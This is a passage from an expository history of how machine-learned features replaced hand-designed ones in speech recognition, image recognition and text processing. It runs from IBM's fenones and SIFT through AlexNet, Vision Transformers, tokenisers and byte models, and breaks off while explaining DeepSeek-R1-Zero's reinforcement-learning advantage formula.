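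Their alternative was the *fenone*, a unit based on one of the 200 labels from the signal processor. A program listened to sample recordings of a word and found the string of fenones that best matched them, at about one per hundredth of a second. Different words share the same fenones, so a new user could train the whole system by reading a short script. In a test on 50 sentences of office correspondence with eight speakers, word error fell from 3.5% with phones to 2.5% with fenones. Both versions used the same trigram language model.

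This is close to a controlled comparison, and phones, the human-defined units, did worse. But fenones also describe a word in much finer detail than phones do, so some of the gain may come from the detail and not from the absence of phonetics. Fenones are also less practical, because adding a new word to a fenone lexicon requires recordings of it, while anyone who knows how to pronounce the word can add it to a phonetic lexicon. Phones in context remained the standard unit for decades.

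### Neural networks and less processed sound

Researchers next removed a step from the measurement of the sound. Recognisers of the 2000s usually cut a recording into overlapping windows of about 25 milliseconds and measured the energy in each of a few dozen frequency bands. The bands followed the mel scale, which imitates human hearing, so they were narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones. After taking logarithms, the program applied a cosine transform and kept about a dozen of the resulting numbers. The transform made the numbers nearly uncorrelated, which suited the standard acoustic models. Those models scored each sound with a mixture of bell curves, and they would have had many more quantities to estimate if they had allowed for correlations between the measurements.

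In 2009 Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Geoffrey Hinton replaced the bell curves with a deep neural network that took in several windows at once and estimated which part of which phone the speaker was uttering. Hinton and researchers from four laboratories reviewed the results in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012). With about 300 hours of training speech, networks cut the word error rate on telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%.

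Networks did not need uncorrelated inputs, and they did better without the cosine transform. On TIMIT, a small standard collection of read sentences, an eight-layer network that received the band energies directly got 20.7% of phones wrong, while a six-layer network that received the transformed energies got 22.4%. The networks differ in depth, so the input may not explain the entire gap. The cosine transform was also more a workaround for the old model than an idea about speech. The researchers kept the mel scale, the hidden Markov model, the phones, the lexicon and the separate language model.

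### Phonemes against letters

By the mid-2010s, end-to-end networks could convert band energies directly into letters without a lexicon. Their success did not prove that phonemes were a bad idea, because the whole design had changed along with the units. In *No Need for a Lexicon?* (2017), Sainath, Prabhavalkar and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the units from that of the design by training the same kind of network at Google to output either phonemes or letters.

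The network has three parts. A listener converts the sound into an internal description, an attention mechanism picks out the moments relevant to the next symbol, and a speller predicts that symbol from those moments and the symbols it has already written. Training used 12,500 hours of American English, made up of 15 million voice-search requests with artificial noise added, and the test used about 14,800 more requests. The stronger model had a wider listener than the weaker one and four attention mechanisms working side by side instead of one. A second experiment trained one model on 27,500 hours from five other groups of English speakers.

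| Training speech | Model | Test speakers | Phonemes, word error (%) | Letters, word error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 hours | Weaker | US | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| 12,500 hours | Stronger | US | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| 27,500 hours | Weaker | India | 31.6 | 18.4 |
| 27,500 hours | Weaker | Britain | 18.1 | 14.1 |
| 27,500 hours | Weaker | South Africa | 18.6 | 13.8 |
| 27,500 hours | Weaker | Nigeria and Ghana | 39.0 | 34.5 |
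| 27,500 hours | Weaker | Kenya | 24.8 | 19.9 |

The letter system only had to join its letters into words. The phoneme system needed a hand-made lexicon to turn phonemes into words and a separate language model to choose between words that sound alike. The team also had to tune the language model's weight, and the error rate was very sensitive to it.

The letter and phoneme systems performed about equally with the weaker American model, but the letter system did better with the stronger one. Sainath and colleagues hypothesize that a stronger network can benefit more from learning sound, spelling and word choice together, as the letter system does, whereas the phoneme system relies on separately trained parts to process its network's output. In one of their examples, a request for easy Metallica songs, the letter system was correct but the phoneme system wrote "AZ Metallica songs". "Easy"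 and "A-Z" (with an American "zee") sound similar, and the phoneme system relied on a language model with no access to the recording to choose between them.

The breakdown of errors partly supports this. In the stronger model, the phoneme system dropped 1.4% of words and added 1.8%, compared with 1.1% and 1.3% for the letter system. It substituted a wrong word slightly less often, 5.4% against 5.6%. The letter system therefore did better overall only because it dropped and added fewer words. Sainath and colleagues think the external language model and its tuning probably caused the phoneme system's dropped words, so the phonemes themselves may have done little harm.

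The phoneme system still did better on proper nouns and rare words. It correctly wrote "Charles Lindbergh" and the place name "Ronkonkoma", where the letter system produced "Lindberg" and "Concord". A letter network can only learn an odd spelling from transcripts that contain it, whereas the phoneme system had a lexicon that already listed such spellings and a language model trained on a billion words of text. The comparison isn't fully controlled, since the phoneme system had more text to learn from. A fairer test would have given the letter system the same language model.

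Model strength can't explain the results for the other accents, where letters easily outperformed phonemes with the weaker design. The problem there was the lexicon, which gave all five groups the same pronunciations although they pronounce many words differently. The phoneme system made errors such as "You kip" for Ukip, the British political party. The team did not try a separate lexicon for each accent, so the 13-point gap for Indian English reflects the poorly fitting lexicon at least as much as the use of phonemes.

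Letters are also human concepts. English spelling is an old, irregular system for writing down speech, and the network learned it from transcripts that people had typed. The experiment replaced the phoneticians' account of how sounds relate to spelling with one the network learned.

### Raw audio and languages with little data

Both of Google's systems still received mel band energies. In *Learning the Speech Front-end with Raw Waveform CLDNNs* (2015), Sainath and other Google researchers had already tried replacing these with the raw sound wave, so that the network learned its own filters. Trained on 2,000 hours of speech, it matched the performance of mel features. Using both together cut errors by a further 3% in relative terms. Hand-made filters based on hearing were evidently close to those a network would learn.

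Many leading systems still take mel energies, a measurement from the study of hearing, as their input. OpenAI's Whisper (2022), trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet, converts mel energies into pieces of words without using phonemes in between. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni (2025) also starts from mel energies, and the company's 2026 recogniser, Qwen3-ASR, builds on it. With this much data, the main pipeline no longer includes a phonetic lexicon. Mel energies probably remain in use because they take little computation and reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all.

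Models that take raw audio as input have done best where transcripts are scarce. Baevski and colleagues' *wav2vec 2.0* (2020) first trains a network on recordings alone. The network converts the wave into a sequence of internal representations, hides some stretches, and learns to pick the right sound unit for each hidden stretch from several candidates. It learns the inventory of units during the same training, much as IBM's fenones came from a machine-made inventory, and many of the units correspond to particular phonemes. After training on 53,000 hours of unlabelled English, the model needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech to reach a word error rate of 4.8% on clear audiobook recordings, with the help of a separate language model.

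Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) extended this approach, from raw audio to written characters, to more than 1,600 languages. The system got fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of the languages, but it reached that level in only about a third of those with under ten hours of training speech.

For languages like these, phonemes may still be the better unit. In *Whistle* (2024), Yusuyin and colleagues compared phonemes with pieces of words by training models on ten languages and then adapting them to new ones. Phonemes gave better results when data for the new language was limited. Languages with different alphabets share many of the same sounds, so a network that has learned a phoneme from Spanish or Russian recordings doesn't have to learn it again for a new language. The team got the phoneme labels from automatic spelling-to-sound converters, accepting the converters' mistakes instead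 of paying experts to write a lexicon for each language.

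## Image recognition before and after AlexNet (1999 to 2025)

LeCun (2013) pointed out in a lecture that most image recognisers before 2012 had the same three-part layout as the speech recognisers of the 2000s. A fixed computation measured the signal, a second stage grouped the measurements without labels, and only the final classifier learned from labelled examples. For images, the fixed computation was usually SIFT or HOG, and most researchers kept using them until a network trained on 1.2 million photographs beat systems built on them by about ten percentage points.

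### From pixels to visual words

David Lowe, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, introduced SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, in 1999. SIFT blurs an image by different amounts and compares the copies to find small regions that stand out. It rotates and rescales each region to a standard orientation and size, then measures how steeply the brightness changes at every pixel and in which direction. If the pixel to the right is 30 units brighter than the one to the left, and the pixel above is 40 units brighter than the one below, the slope has a size of √(30² + 40²) = 50 and points about 53° above the horizontal. SIFT divides the region into a 4-by-4 grid of cells and adds up the slopes in each of eight directions within each cell. This gives a list of 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers, called a descriptor.

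Each step puts knowledge about photographs into a formula. If the whole scene gets brighter by 20 units, the differences between pixels stay the same. Doubling the contrast doubles all 128 numbers in a descriptor, so the program scales each descriptor to a fixed length to cancel the change. HOG, the histogram of oriented gradients, uses the same kind of measurement on a regular grid across the whole image. Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs published it in 2005 for finding pedestrians.

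A photograph can produce thousands of descriptors, and no two photographs produce the same ones. To make images comparable, researchers built a *visual vocabulary* by clustering. A program collects descriptors from many training images and picks, say, 500 starting points among them. It assigns each descriptor to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of the descriptors assigned to it, and repeats until the points stop moving. Each of the 500 final points is a "visual word". The program can describe any image by a histogram, a count of how many of the image's descriptors are nearest to each word.

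The histogram doesn't record where things are in the image. To keep some of that information, researchers often computed separate histograms for the whole image, its 4 quarters and the 16 cells of a 4 × 4 grid, which turned 500 numbers into 21 × 500 = 10,500.

The last step was usually a *support vector machine*. In its simplest form, this is a linear classifier, like the one that fails on XOR, trained to leave the widest possible gap between two classes. If each training image has a histogram x and a label y of +1 or −1, training finds the shortest weight vector w, and a bias b, for which y(w·x + b) is at least 1 for every image. The gap is 2 divided by the length of w, so the shortest w gives the widest gap. In practice, training allows some violations but penalizes them. A support vector machine can also use a measure of similarity between images instead of the raw counts. One such measure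 takes the smaller of the two counts for each word and adds them up, so histograms of (4, 1, 0) and (2, 3, 1) have a similarity of 2 + 1 + 0 = 3.

This was close to the best anyone could do. ImageNet is a collection of millions of labelled photographs, and its organisers ran a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017. The contest's official report, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), describes a University of Amsterdam entry that won the 2011 prize for locating objects. The entry used colour versions of SIFT, a visual vocabulary, histograms over parts of the image, and a support vector machine with the similarity measure above. Other leading entries replaced the simple counts with *Fisher vectors*, which also record how the descriptors near each word differ from it on average.

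Only part of the pipeline was therefore hand-made. People designed the descriptor, but a program found the visual words, and nobody chose what they stood for. A word might correspond to wheel rims, window corners, or a pattern that has no name.

### Why researchers trusted hand-made features

In the widely read 2012 article *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, Domingos wrote that "easily the most important factor" in whether a project succeeds is the features used. Most of the effort in a project typically went into them. Learning algorithms could be general-purpose, but features depended on knowledge of the field. Domingos called automating this work one of the holy grails of machine learning and explained why the usual method fell short. A program would generate many candidate features and keep those that best predicted the answer on their own. But if the answer is the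 XOR of several inputs, each input alone carries no information, so the program would discard the inputs it needed. Testing combinations took too long or led to *overfitting*, in which a model fits accidents of the training data that do not recur in new cases.

Vision researchers also built their careers around designing features. According to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a standard kind of paper presented a new set of feature functions and showed that it improved results.

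Small datasets were also a good practical reason to use hand-made features. The usual collections held tens of thousands of labelled images. In his lecture *Deep Learning*, LeCun (2008) argued for learned features but conceded that fixed features with a support vector machine or a similar classifier were the only design that could work with 30 training images per category. A network that has to learn its own edge detectors from so few images is at a serious disadvantage against a program that starts with SIFT.

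### The 2012 contest

The ImageNet contest gave every team about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, with 150,000 more for testing. Its main measure was *top-5 error*, the share of test images whose correct category was not among a program's five best guesses.

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. It took in a 224-by-224 colour image, prepared only by resizing, cropping and subtracting each pixel's average value across the training images. The first of its five convolutional layers had 96 filters, each covering an 11-by-11 patch. Three fully connected layers followed, the last with one output per category. The network had 60 million adjustable parameters, compared with fewer than 10,000 in LeCun's 1989 digit reader.

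AlexNet's error rate is usually given as 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used Fisher vectors. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the team's own paper, shows that the 15.3% came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images. Five networks trained only on the contest's images had an error rate of 16.4%, and a single one had 18.2%. The fair comparison is between 16.4% and 26.2%, because the runner-up also averaged several classifiers. That gap of 9.8 points is still large for a contest in which the second- to fourth-placed teams were within one point of each other.

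| Year | Winner in classification | Features | Top-5 error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | Hand-made | 28.2 |
| 2011 | Xerox | Hand-made | 25.8 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | Learned | 16.4 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Learned | 11.7 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Learned | 6.7 |
| 2015 | ResNet | Learned | 3.57 |
| 2017 | SENet | Learned | 2.25 |

A trained person gets about 5% wrong on this task, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), so ResNet passed human accuracy in 2015 on test images of the same kind as its training images. Networks of this type relied heavily on texture, and changes too slight for a person to notice could cause them to misclassify an image.

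### What else AlexNet changed

The contest was not a controlled comparison of learned and hand-made features, because the entries also differed in several other ways. The amount of data cannot explain the gap between the error rates of 16.4% and 26.2%, since all the teams had the same 1.2 million images.

For computing power, the team wrote its own software to run AlexNet's convolutions on graphics processors (GPUs), and training took five to six days on two of them. The network's hidden units output max(0, x) for an input x, as in the textbook XOR network, instead of following an S-shaped curve. In a smaller test, a network with these units reached the same training error six times faster than one using the S-shaped curve.

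The team also used several methods to prevent overfitting. During training, the program took random 224-by-224 crops from 256-by-256 images and mirrored half of them. This multiplied the training set by 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048, though the copies were very similar. The program also varied the colour and intensity of the lighting. In two of the ordinary layers it used *dropout*, which switches off each hidden unit with probability one half each time the network receives an image, so that no unit can depend on particular others.

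The paper reports how much some of these choices reduced the error on the 2010 test set, where AlexNet had an error of 17.0% and the best published hand-made system had 25.7%. Spreading a larger network over two GPUs cut the error by 1.2 points, evening out the activity of neighbouring filters cut it by another 1.2, and changing how the network summarised neighbouring positions cut it by 0.3. Averaging the predictions for ten crops of each test image cut it by 1.3. If these effects simply added up, they would account for 4.0 of the 8.7 points between the two systems. The paper gives no such figures for dropout or random crops, but the network overfitted substantially when either was left out. Learned features probably account for much of the advantage, but this network could not have learned good ones without the other changes.

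AlexNet still relied on human knowledge. Krizhevsky and colleagues argued that convolution builds in strong and mostly correct assumptions about images. They also mirrored pictures to get more training examples, which relies on a person knowing that a mirrored cat is still a cat. People supplied the labels by sorting photographs into categories taken from an existing dictionary of English nouns.

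Most of the 96 filters in AlexNet's first layer responded to edges and stripes at particular angles, and the rest to blobs of colour. SIFT also begins by measuring the direction of edges, so this layer had mostly learned what people had already designed. The later layers differed more from the older pipeline, which at that stage only grouped features into clusters and counted how many fell in each.

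### Reusing the features on other tasks

A better way to isolate the features is to take them out of the network and give them to an ordinary classifier. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) trained a network of AlexNet's design on ImageNet, froze it, and used the activity of its later layers as features for new tasks, such as recognising types of scene and telling bird species apart. Simple classifiers trained on these features beat the best published results on several of the tasks.

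One of their tests measured out-of-distribution generalisation by training a support vector machine to recognise office objects in Amazon product photographs, then testing it on webcam pictures. It got about 11% right with SURF, a hand-made descriptor similar to SIFT, and about 52% with the network's features. The classifier and its training pictures were the same in both cases, but the network had already learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, which a fixed formula like SURF cannot do.

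*CNN Features off-the-shelf* (2014) repeated the exercise with OverFeat, another network trained on ImageNet, on a wider range of tasks, including finding pictures of the same building. Simple classifiers using OverFeat's features competed well with systems that specialists had tuned for each task. The image-search tests compared the features only with methods that use little memory, so they don't show that the features beat every hand-made system. The paper still concluded that convolutional networks should become the first thing to try on practically any visual recognition task.

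Some layers of a trained network are more reusable than others. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) split ImageNet's 1,000 categories into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of the A network, froze them, and trained new layers on top to recognise the B categories. As a control, they did the same with layers copied from the B network.

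The first two layers worked about as well on the other half as on their own, which is consistent with them being general detectors of edges and colours. Copying more layers lowered performance for two reasons. Later layers are more specific to the categories they were trained on. Neighbouring layers also adapt to each other during training, so freezing one and retraining the next can lower performance even when the task stays the same. This second effect showed up in the control and was strongest in the middle of the network. Without the control, the whole loss would have seemed to come from specialised features.

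Transfer was also weaker when one half of the data contained natural things and the other man-made ones, though even features learned on a dissimilar task could be better than random ones. When the researchers let the copied layers keep learning on the new task, the network did slightly better than one trained on that task from scratch. Yosinski and colleagues found this surprising, since the new task had plenty of data.

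### How the vision community reacted

Early in 2012, several months before the contest, LeCun wrote to the organisers of CVPR, a leading vision conference, to withdraw a paper about a network that labelled every pixel of a photograph as road, sky, building and so on. The network had beaten the published results on three standard datasets and was much faster than its rivals. LeCun complained that the reviewers had treated the absence of hand-made features as a weakness, and sent the paper to a machine learning conference, which accepted it. In a later preface to their own paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recalled the reviewers objecting that a neural network gives no insight into how to design a vision system.

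This objection has some merit, because the builder of a SIFT pipeline could give a reason for every step of the descriptor, whereas training a network does not reveal why its filters work. But the reviewers were wrong to expect that a system without such reasons would also be less accurate.

For *Neurons spike back* (2018), the sociologists Cardon, Cointet and Mazières interviewed French computer scientists about this period. One said that from the mid-1990s only about five laboratories in the world could get deep networks to work. Another objection was mathematical. The error of a support vector machine is *convex*, so a program moving steadily downhill will reach the lowest possible value. A network's error has no such guarantee, and training can get stuck, as it sometimes did on XOR. But the guarantee covers only how well the classifier fits the features it receives, so it helps little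 if the features are poor. LeCun called the preference for guarantees "convexitis". In 2007, the group's members organised their own meeting near the main machine learning conference after it had turned down their papers.

An interviewee remembered established researchers protesting, when the 2012 result was announced, that such a method could not work. LeCun answered a question about whether the models could cope with an object that moved within the image. Fei-Fei Li, who had led the creation of ImageNet, then asked whether the models were different from those of the 1980s, and LeCun replied that they were exactly the same. The interviewee got some details wrong, describing Krizhevsky as about 17 years old and giving the network 100 million parameters instead of 60 million. But LeCun's reported answer agrees with what Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote, that networks of the 1980s had lacked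 labelled data and computing power.

AlexNet was the only deep learning entry in the 2012 ImageNet contest, as *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) notes, but by 2014 nearly every entry used deep learning. Hand-made features lasted slightly longer in object detection, where the 2013 winner still used colour descriptors and a visual vocabulary, with a network only to adjust the scores. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts* also argues that ImageNet moved evaluation towards settings with abundant data and computing power, where deep learning does best.

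According to Cardon and colleagues, researchers still designed by hand, but they now designed the network's architecture instead of features. They chose the number of layers and the connections between them, and adjusted dozens of settings by trial and error. An older researcher in the study compared this to a hacker's work and found the new papers frightening to read.

### Removing convolution

Convolution was the main way that network architectures built in assumptions about images. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google removed most of the convolution. Their Vision Transformer adapts the transformer, a type of network that other researchers had developed to translate text.

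The program cuts a 224-by-224 image into 14 × 14 = 196 square patches, each with 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The network multiplies these values by learned weights to produce an internal description of the patch, then adds a learned list of numbers for the patch's position. Each of the following layers uses attention to update every patch's description with information from all the others. The network computes a relevance score for each pair of patches and converts each patch's scores into weights that add up to 1. With only two patches, for example, scores of 2 and 0 become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The network then takes the weighted average of all the patches' contributions and bases the patch's new description on it.

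A convolutional filter can combine only neighbouring pixels, so information from distant parts of an image is combined only in later layers. The Vision Transformer can combine information from opposite corners in the first layer, but it has to learn from examples that neighbouring patches usually matter more. It also has to learn which patches are neighbours, because the numbers that represent each patch's position start out random. After training, nearby patches had similar position numbers, so the network had learned the layout of the grid. People still built in some structure by dividing the image into square patches and applying the same weights to each one.

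The results depended on the amount of training data. With only ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million images the gap mostly closed, and with Google's private collection of about 300 million labelled images, the transformers were more accurate. The largest transformer classified 88.55% of ImageNet's test images correctly with its first guess, compared with 87.54% for a large convolutional network trained on the same collection, and took about a quarter as much computation to train.

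Those figures mix the effect of data with differences in size and training. For a cleaner test, the team trained a small transformer and a convolutional network of similar computational cost on random subsets of the private collection. The transformer did much worse than the convolutional network with 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more. Locality thus works like SIFT, making up for missing examples when the dataset is small and becoming less useful, or even restrictive, when there are enough examples.

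The threshold also depends on the training method. Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook trained a transformer of the same design as Google's on ImageNet alone and raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 81.8%, mainly by distorting and mixing the training images much more heavily. These changes to the images put human knowledge back in through the training examples. Accuracy rose further when the transformer also learned to imitate the answers of another network, and a convolutional network worked better as the teacher than another transformer did. In 2022, researchers at Facebook and Berkeley modernised a convolutional network, trained it with similar methods, and matched the transformers of the time. Part of the transformer's apparent advantage had come from comparisons with convolutional networks trained by older methods.

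### Learning from images without labels

All these networks still learned from images that people had labelled by category. In 2012, Krizhevsky and colleagues expected that training on unlabelled images would help, but they left it out to keep their experiments simple. More than a decade later, training without labels produces features nearly as good as the best ones learned with labels.

Meta's DINOv3 (2025), a Vision Transformer with about 7 billion parameters, learned from 1.7 billion images without labels or captions. Training uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The program takes several crops of one photograph and distorts their colours, and the student learns to match its output for some crops to the teacher's output for others. The student also learns to predict the teacher's output for patches hidden from it. The teacher's weights are a running average of the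 student's, so no person supplies the answers. To stop the two networks from agreeing by giving the same output for every image, the training method forces the outputs to vary.

To test the features, researchers freeze the network and train a linear classifier on top, which does use labels. On ImageNet, this classifier got 88.4% right with DINOv3's features and 89.5% with those of Google's ViT-22B, which has about three times as many parameters and learned from roughly 4 billion labelled images. The model trained with labels was therefore still slightly better at naming the main object in a picture, but the two models differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to labels alone.

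DINOv3 did much better at tasks that require describing every part of an image. On a standard test of labelling each pixel, again with a linear classifier, it scored about 56 out of 100 for the overlap between predicted and true regions. SigLIP 2, a Google model that learned mainly from images paired with captions, scored about 43. A likely reason is that labels and captions usually name what is in a picture without indicating where each thing begins and ends, so a network can learn to match them to images without keeping that information.

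David Fan, Shengbang Tong and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* by training one series of models with captions and another without, on the same 2 billion web images. They then connected each model to a language model that answered questions about pictures. The models trained with captions did better at small sizes, but those trained without them improved faster as they grew and had caught up on average at 7 billion parameters, even though the test involved language. Selecting training images that contained writing further improved the caption-free models' ability to read charts and documents.

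## Text processing from parsers to reasoning models (2011 to 2026)

In 2011, a year before AlexNet, most programs that analysed text still worked in grammatical stages, each with its own hand-made features. Text had an advantage over images because anyone could collect almost unlimited amounts of it without paying for labels. This supply of text made most of the grammatical features unnecessary.

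### Taggers, parsers and role labellers

Programs used several tools in sequence to work out who did what in a sentence such as "John ate the apple". A part-of-speech tagger labelled each word as a noun, a verb and so on. A parser then arranged the words in a tree, with "the apple" as a noun phrase inside the longer phrase "ate the apple". An entity recogniser marked "John" as a person. Finally, a semantic role labeller marked John as the one eating and the apple as the thing eaten. Later tools used the output of earlier ones, so a tagging mistake could cause further mistakes.

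*Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (Collobert, Weston and colleagues, 2011) describes the features used by the best of these programs. Role labellers used the path through the parse tree from a word to the verb, whether the word came before or after the verb, and whether the sentence was active or passive. Entity recognisers used prefixes, suffixes and gazetteers (long lists of known names). Researchers chose features by linguistic intuition and then by trial and error, and harder tasks needed more features.

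### Learning from raw words

Collobert and colleagues wanted one network design for all these tasks, with almost no linguistic features. Their network keeps a table of 100,000 words with an embedding of 50 numbers for each. The embeddings start out random, and training adjusts them along with the network's other weights. To tag a word, the network looks up the embeddings for that word and its two neighbours on each side, appends five numbers per word to represent capital letters, and feeds all 5 × 55 = 275 numbers to a layer of 300 hidden units. The output is a score for every possible tag. In role labelling, the verb may be far from the word being tagged, so for that task the network applies convolution to the whole sentence.

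The team measured tagging by the percentage of words with the right tag. For the other tasks they used F1, which penalises both missed items and false ones. If a text contains 100 names and a program marks 90, 80 of them correctly, its F1 is 2 × 80 / (90 + 100) = 0.84, or 84 on the scale used here.

| Task | Engineered system | Network, labelled text only | With word numbers from unlabelled text | With hand-made features added | Features added |
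|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (accuracy) | 97.24 | 96.37 | 97.20 | 97.29 | Last two letters of each word |
| Short phrases (F1) | 94.29 | 90.33 | 93.63 | 94.32 | Part-of-speech tags |
| Names (F1) | 89.31 | 81.47 | 88.67 | 89.59 | Gazetteer of 8,000 names |
| Semantic roles (F1) | 77.92 | 70.99 | 74.15 | 76.06 | One parse tree |

Trained only on labelled text, the network did worse than the engineered systems on every task. The labelled collections had at most about a million words, and most words in the table occurred only a few times, so training hardly changed their random starting values. In one network, the nearest neighbours of "France" included "persuade" and "Blackstock".

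The team therefore trained the table on 852 million words of unlabelled text from Wikipedia and Reuters news. The program took a stretch of 11 words, replaced the middle one with another word from the dictionary, and trained the network to give the real text a higher score, s, than the altered text's score, s′. The penalty is max(0, 1 − s + s′), so scores of 2.0 and 1.5 give a penalty of 0.5, and the penalty is zero once s exceeds s′ by at least 1. After weeks of training, the nearest neighbours of "France" were Austria, Belgium and Germany. Starting the tagging networks from this table narrowed the gap for names from 7.84 points to 0.64, but closed only about half the gap for semantic roles.

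The network still had assumptions about language built in. Some tags cannot follow others; a word cannot continue a name, for example, if no name has started. The designers therefore had the network learn a score for each pair of neighbouring tags and choose the sequence with the best total. Without this step, the F1 for semantic roles fell from 70.99 to 55.40. This inductive bias mattered far more than any feature the team later added.

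### Adding the hand-made features back

In a section called "The Temptation", the team gave the network some common hand-made features. This was close to a controlled comparison, because the network and its training text stayed the same. Adding a gazetteer raised the score for names by 0.92 points, probably because it contains whole phrases, whereas the network had learned only about single words. "United" and "bicycle" are ordinary words, but "United Bicycle" may be a company. Adding the parse tree raised the score for semantic roles by 1.91 points. Part-of-speech tags helped the network find phrases but not names, much as they had not improved IBM's language model.

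Some of these gains are too small to trust. In ten training runs from different random starts, the F1 for phrases ranged from 93.99 to 94.32 and averaged 94.17. The published 94.32 equals the best of the ten runs, and the average is slightly below the engineered system's score. For semantic roles, the network scored lower than the engineered system, but that system used six parse trees. When each used one tree, the network scored 75.42 on the validation data and the engineered system scored 74.76.

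Hand-made features therefore still contained a little information that the network had not learned from 852 million words. They were also slow to compute. The released version of the network, which used its own phrase finder instead of a full parser, labelled the roles in the test set in 51 seconds, compared with 6,253 seconds for the engineered system. Its F1 score was about two and a half points lower. Collobert and colleagues acknowledged the objection that language researchers would be discarding painfully acquired expertise, but replied that features designed for one task are of little use for the next.

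### Translation and pretrained language models

Some older translation programs used parse trees to decide which words belonged together and how to reorder them. From 2014, researchers trained single networks to translate without a parser, using only sentences paired with their translations. With attention, a network could learn from these pairs which source words mattered for the next word of the output.

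Pretrained language models then did the same for most other tasks. Collobert and colleagues' table has one list of numbers per word, so "bank" has the same description in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. A pretrained model such as Google's BERT (2018) learns to predict missing words from the surrounding text, and its description of each word depends on the whole sentence. Developers then train the whole model a little further on their own task. The model's description already includes much of the context that a parse tree used to supply, and researchers later found considerable grammatical structure inside such models. Parse trees still had some use as inputs, but they no longer added enough to justify running a separate program that made its own mistakes.

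### The tokeniser

Modern language models still have one separate stage, a tokeniser, which cuts text into pieces called tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The tokeniser avoids a problem with Collobert and colleagues' network, which treated every word outside its dictionary as the same "rare" word and so would be unsuitable for writing text.

The usual way to split text into tokens, byte-pair encoding (BPE), was first used to compress files. It starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair. In the words "the", "then", "other" and "this", the most common pair is "t" and "h", which occurs four times, so "th" becomes a token. Next, "th" and "e", which occur together three times, merge into "the". "Then" is now split into "the" and "n", and "other" into "o", "the" and "r", although "other" is unrelated to "the". *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find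 Them* (2026) reports that vocabularies have grown from about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 to 262,000 in Google's Gemma 3.

A program chooses the tokens by counting, so they are hardly human concepts. But people choose the method and the vocabulary size, and the language model cannot change the resulting tokens if they fit poorly. Developers choose the method more for convenience and precedent than for linguistic merit. A rival method produces pieces that better match the meaningful parts of words, but *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) explains that developers seldom use it because it is harder to implement. BPE has fast software, and influential early models used it.

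The alternative is to give the model raw bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 in which computers store text. The main difficulty is the extra computation. If a token averages four bytes, a byte model must process four times as many positions, and attention compares sixteen times as many pairs. Most byte models therefore group bytes inside the network. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer starts a new group where the next byte is hard to predict, while H-Net learns the group boundaries during end-to-end training.

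Tests from late 2026 gave mixed results on whether removing the tokeniser helps. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) compared two models of about 350 million parameters, trained on the same data. One read bytes in fixed groups of four, and the other used a BPE vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens. The byte model was better at manipulating characters, while the BPE model was better at recalling facts and on two multiple-choice tests. The two models tied on the remaining tasks.

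The same paper warns of a testing mistake that can make a byte model wrongly appear to win. To compare models with different vocabularies, researchers use bits per byte, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A score of 0.600 means that the model gives each correct byte a probability of about 66% on average. In a fair test on computer code, the BPE model scored 0.600 and clearly beat the byte model. When the test used passages longer than the BPE model had handled in training, its score worsened to 0.843, and the byte model appeared to win.

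*Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer advantage for bytes. It used ordinary transformers, without special machinery for grouping bytes, and two techniques to improve training. The byte models consistently outperformed token-based ones as size increased. They also learned something like a tokeniser, in that certain positions collected information about the bytes around them. Up to a quarter of the middle layers could work from these local summaries alone without lowering performance. However, byte sequences are longer and so take more computation, which may explain some of the advantage.

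### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

By the mid-2020s, language models could do much better on hard problems if they wrote out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before answering. Developers usually taught models to do this by having them imitate worked solutions, many written by people. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek tried training a model without worked solutions. Its researchers suspected that human solutions might hold a model back, partly because people seldom write down the checking and second thoughts that led to an answer.

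DeepSeek built R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion parameters that had learned to predict text. It trained the model by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program makes attempts and training makes the more highly rewarded ones more likely. Each prompt used a short template with instructions to reason first and then answer. A rule-based program checked the final answer against the known one, or ran the model's code on test cases. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning and answer were in the required format, but not on the content of the reasoning.

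For each question, the model produced 16 attempts. Training compared each attempt's reward r with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

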